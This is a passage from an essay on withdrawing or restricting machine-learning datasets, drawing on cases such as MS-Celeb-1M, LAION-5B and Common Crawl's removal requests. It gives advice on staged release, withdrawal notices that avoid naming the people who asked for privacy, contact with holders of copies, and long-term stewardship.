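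Some of these users had no clear reason to stop. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of faces, also in June 2019, and told a newspaper that the research challenge it was used for had ended. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) then openly used a cleaned copy from Imperial College London to study how being in such a dataset affects a person. Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclose training them on parts of LAION-5B.

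A releaser can open a restricted file later but can't recall a public one, so it makes sense to start one level stricter than the test suggests. Six months of access by request would reveal many of the problems that outsiders are good at finding. The releaser should announce the opening date in advance, since temporary restrictions easily become permanent.

Withdrawing a dataset is more useful if its creators have prepared for it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) asks creators to decide before release who will maintain a dataset, how users will hear about changes, and what will happen to old versions. Labels in a separate file are easier to withdraw, because the corpus still works without them. *LAION-5B* (2022) notes that when a website deletes a picture, the picture automatically drops out of a dataset of links, though anyone who already downloaded it still has it.

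Common Crawl can't edit its published archive files without breaking them. Skrenta (2025) writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl responds to publishers' removal requests by leaving the pages out of later crawls and hiding them from its public search tools. Press Gazette cites a report in The Atlantic that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Hiding pages from search keeps casual readers from finding them, but a releaser who does only this shouldn't say the pages have been removed.

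Notices that tell people who hold copies what to remove can create a new index of the sensitive material. Common Crawl (2025) publishes every legal opt-out request it receives so that users know which sites to exclude. This works for newspapers, which want their objections known, but a similar list of private individuals would point to everyone who had asked for privacy. To protect those individuals, the notice should ask holders to delete the whole old version and download the new one, without naming what changed.

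The releaser also needs a way to reach people who hold copies of the dataset. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of manipulated videos of consenting volunteers, will go only to verified institutions that sign a data-use agreement, so its makers will know whom to contact. For an open download, the best substitute for a contact list is a permanent page. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends keeping a withdrawn dataset's page online with a report on why it was withdrawn. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) lists other things to settle, including a timeline, a way for current users to appeal, and a request that future authors confirm they aren't using the old version.

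Removal requests need a quick response because people keep copying a dataset after its release. *The Moltbook Files* promises to acknowledge requests within 24 hours and act on them within 30 days, which is slow for an exposed home address. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, the day after their release, when few people could have had copies. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and clarified this in the dataset's documentation. It had taken no further action as of January 8, 2026.

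A dataset's makers may eventually be impossible to reach. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organizations keep lists of withdrawn datasets, so that someone can still issue a withdrawal notice. A research group whose funding ends in two years should find an organization willing to do this before it publishes the labels.
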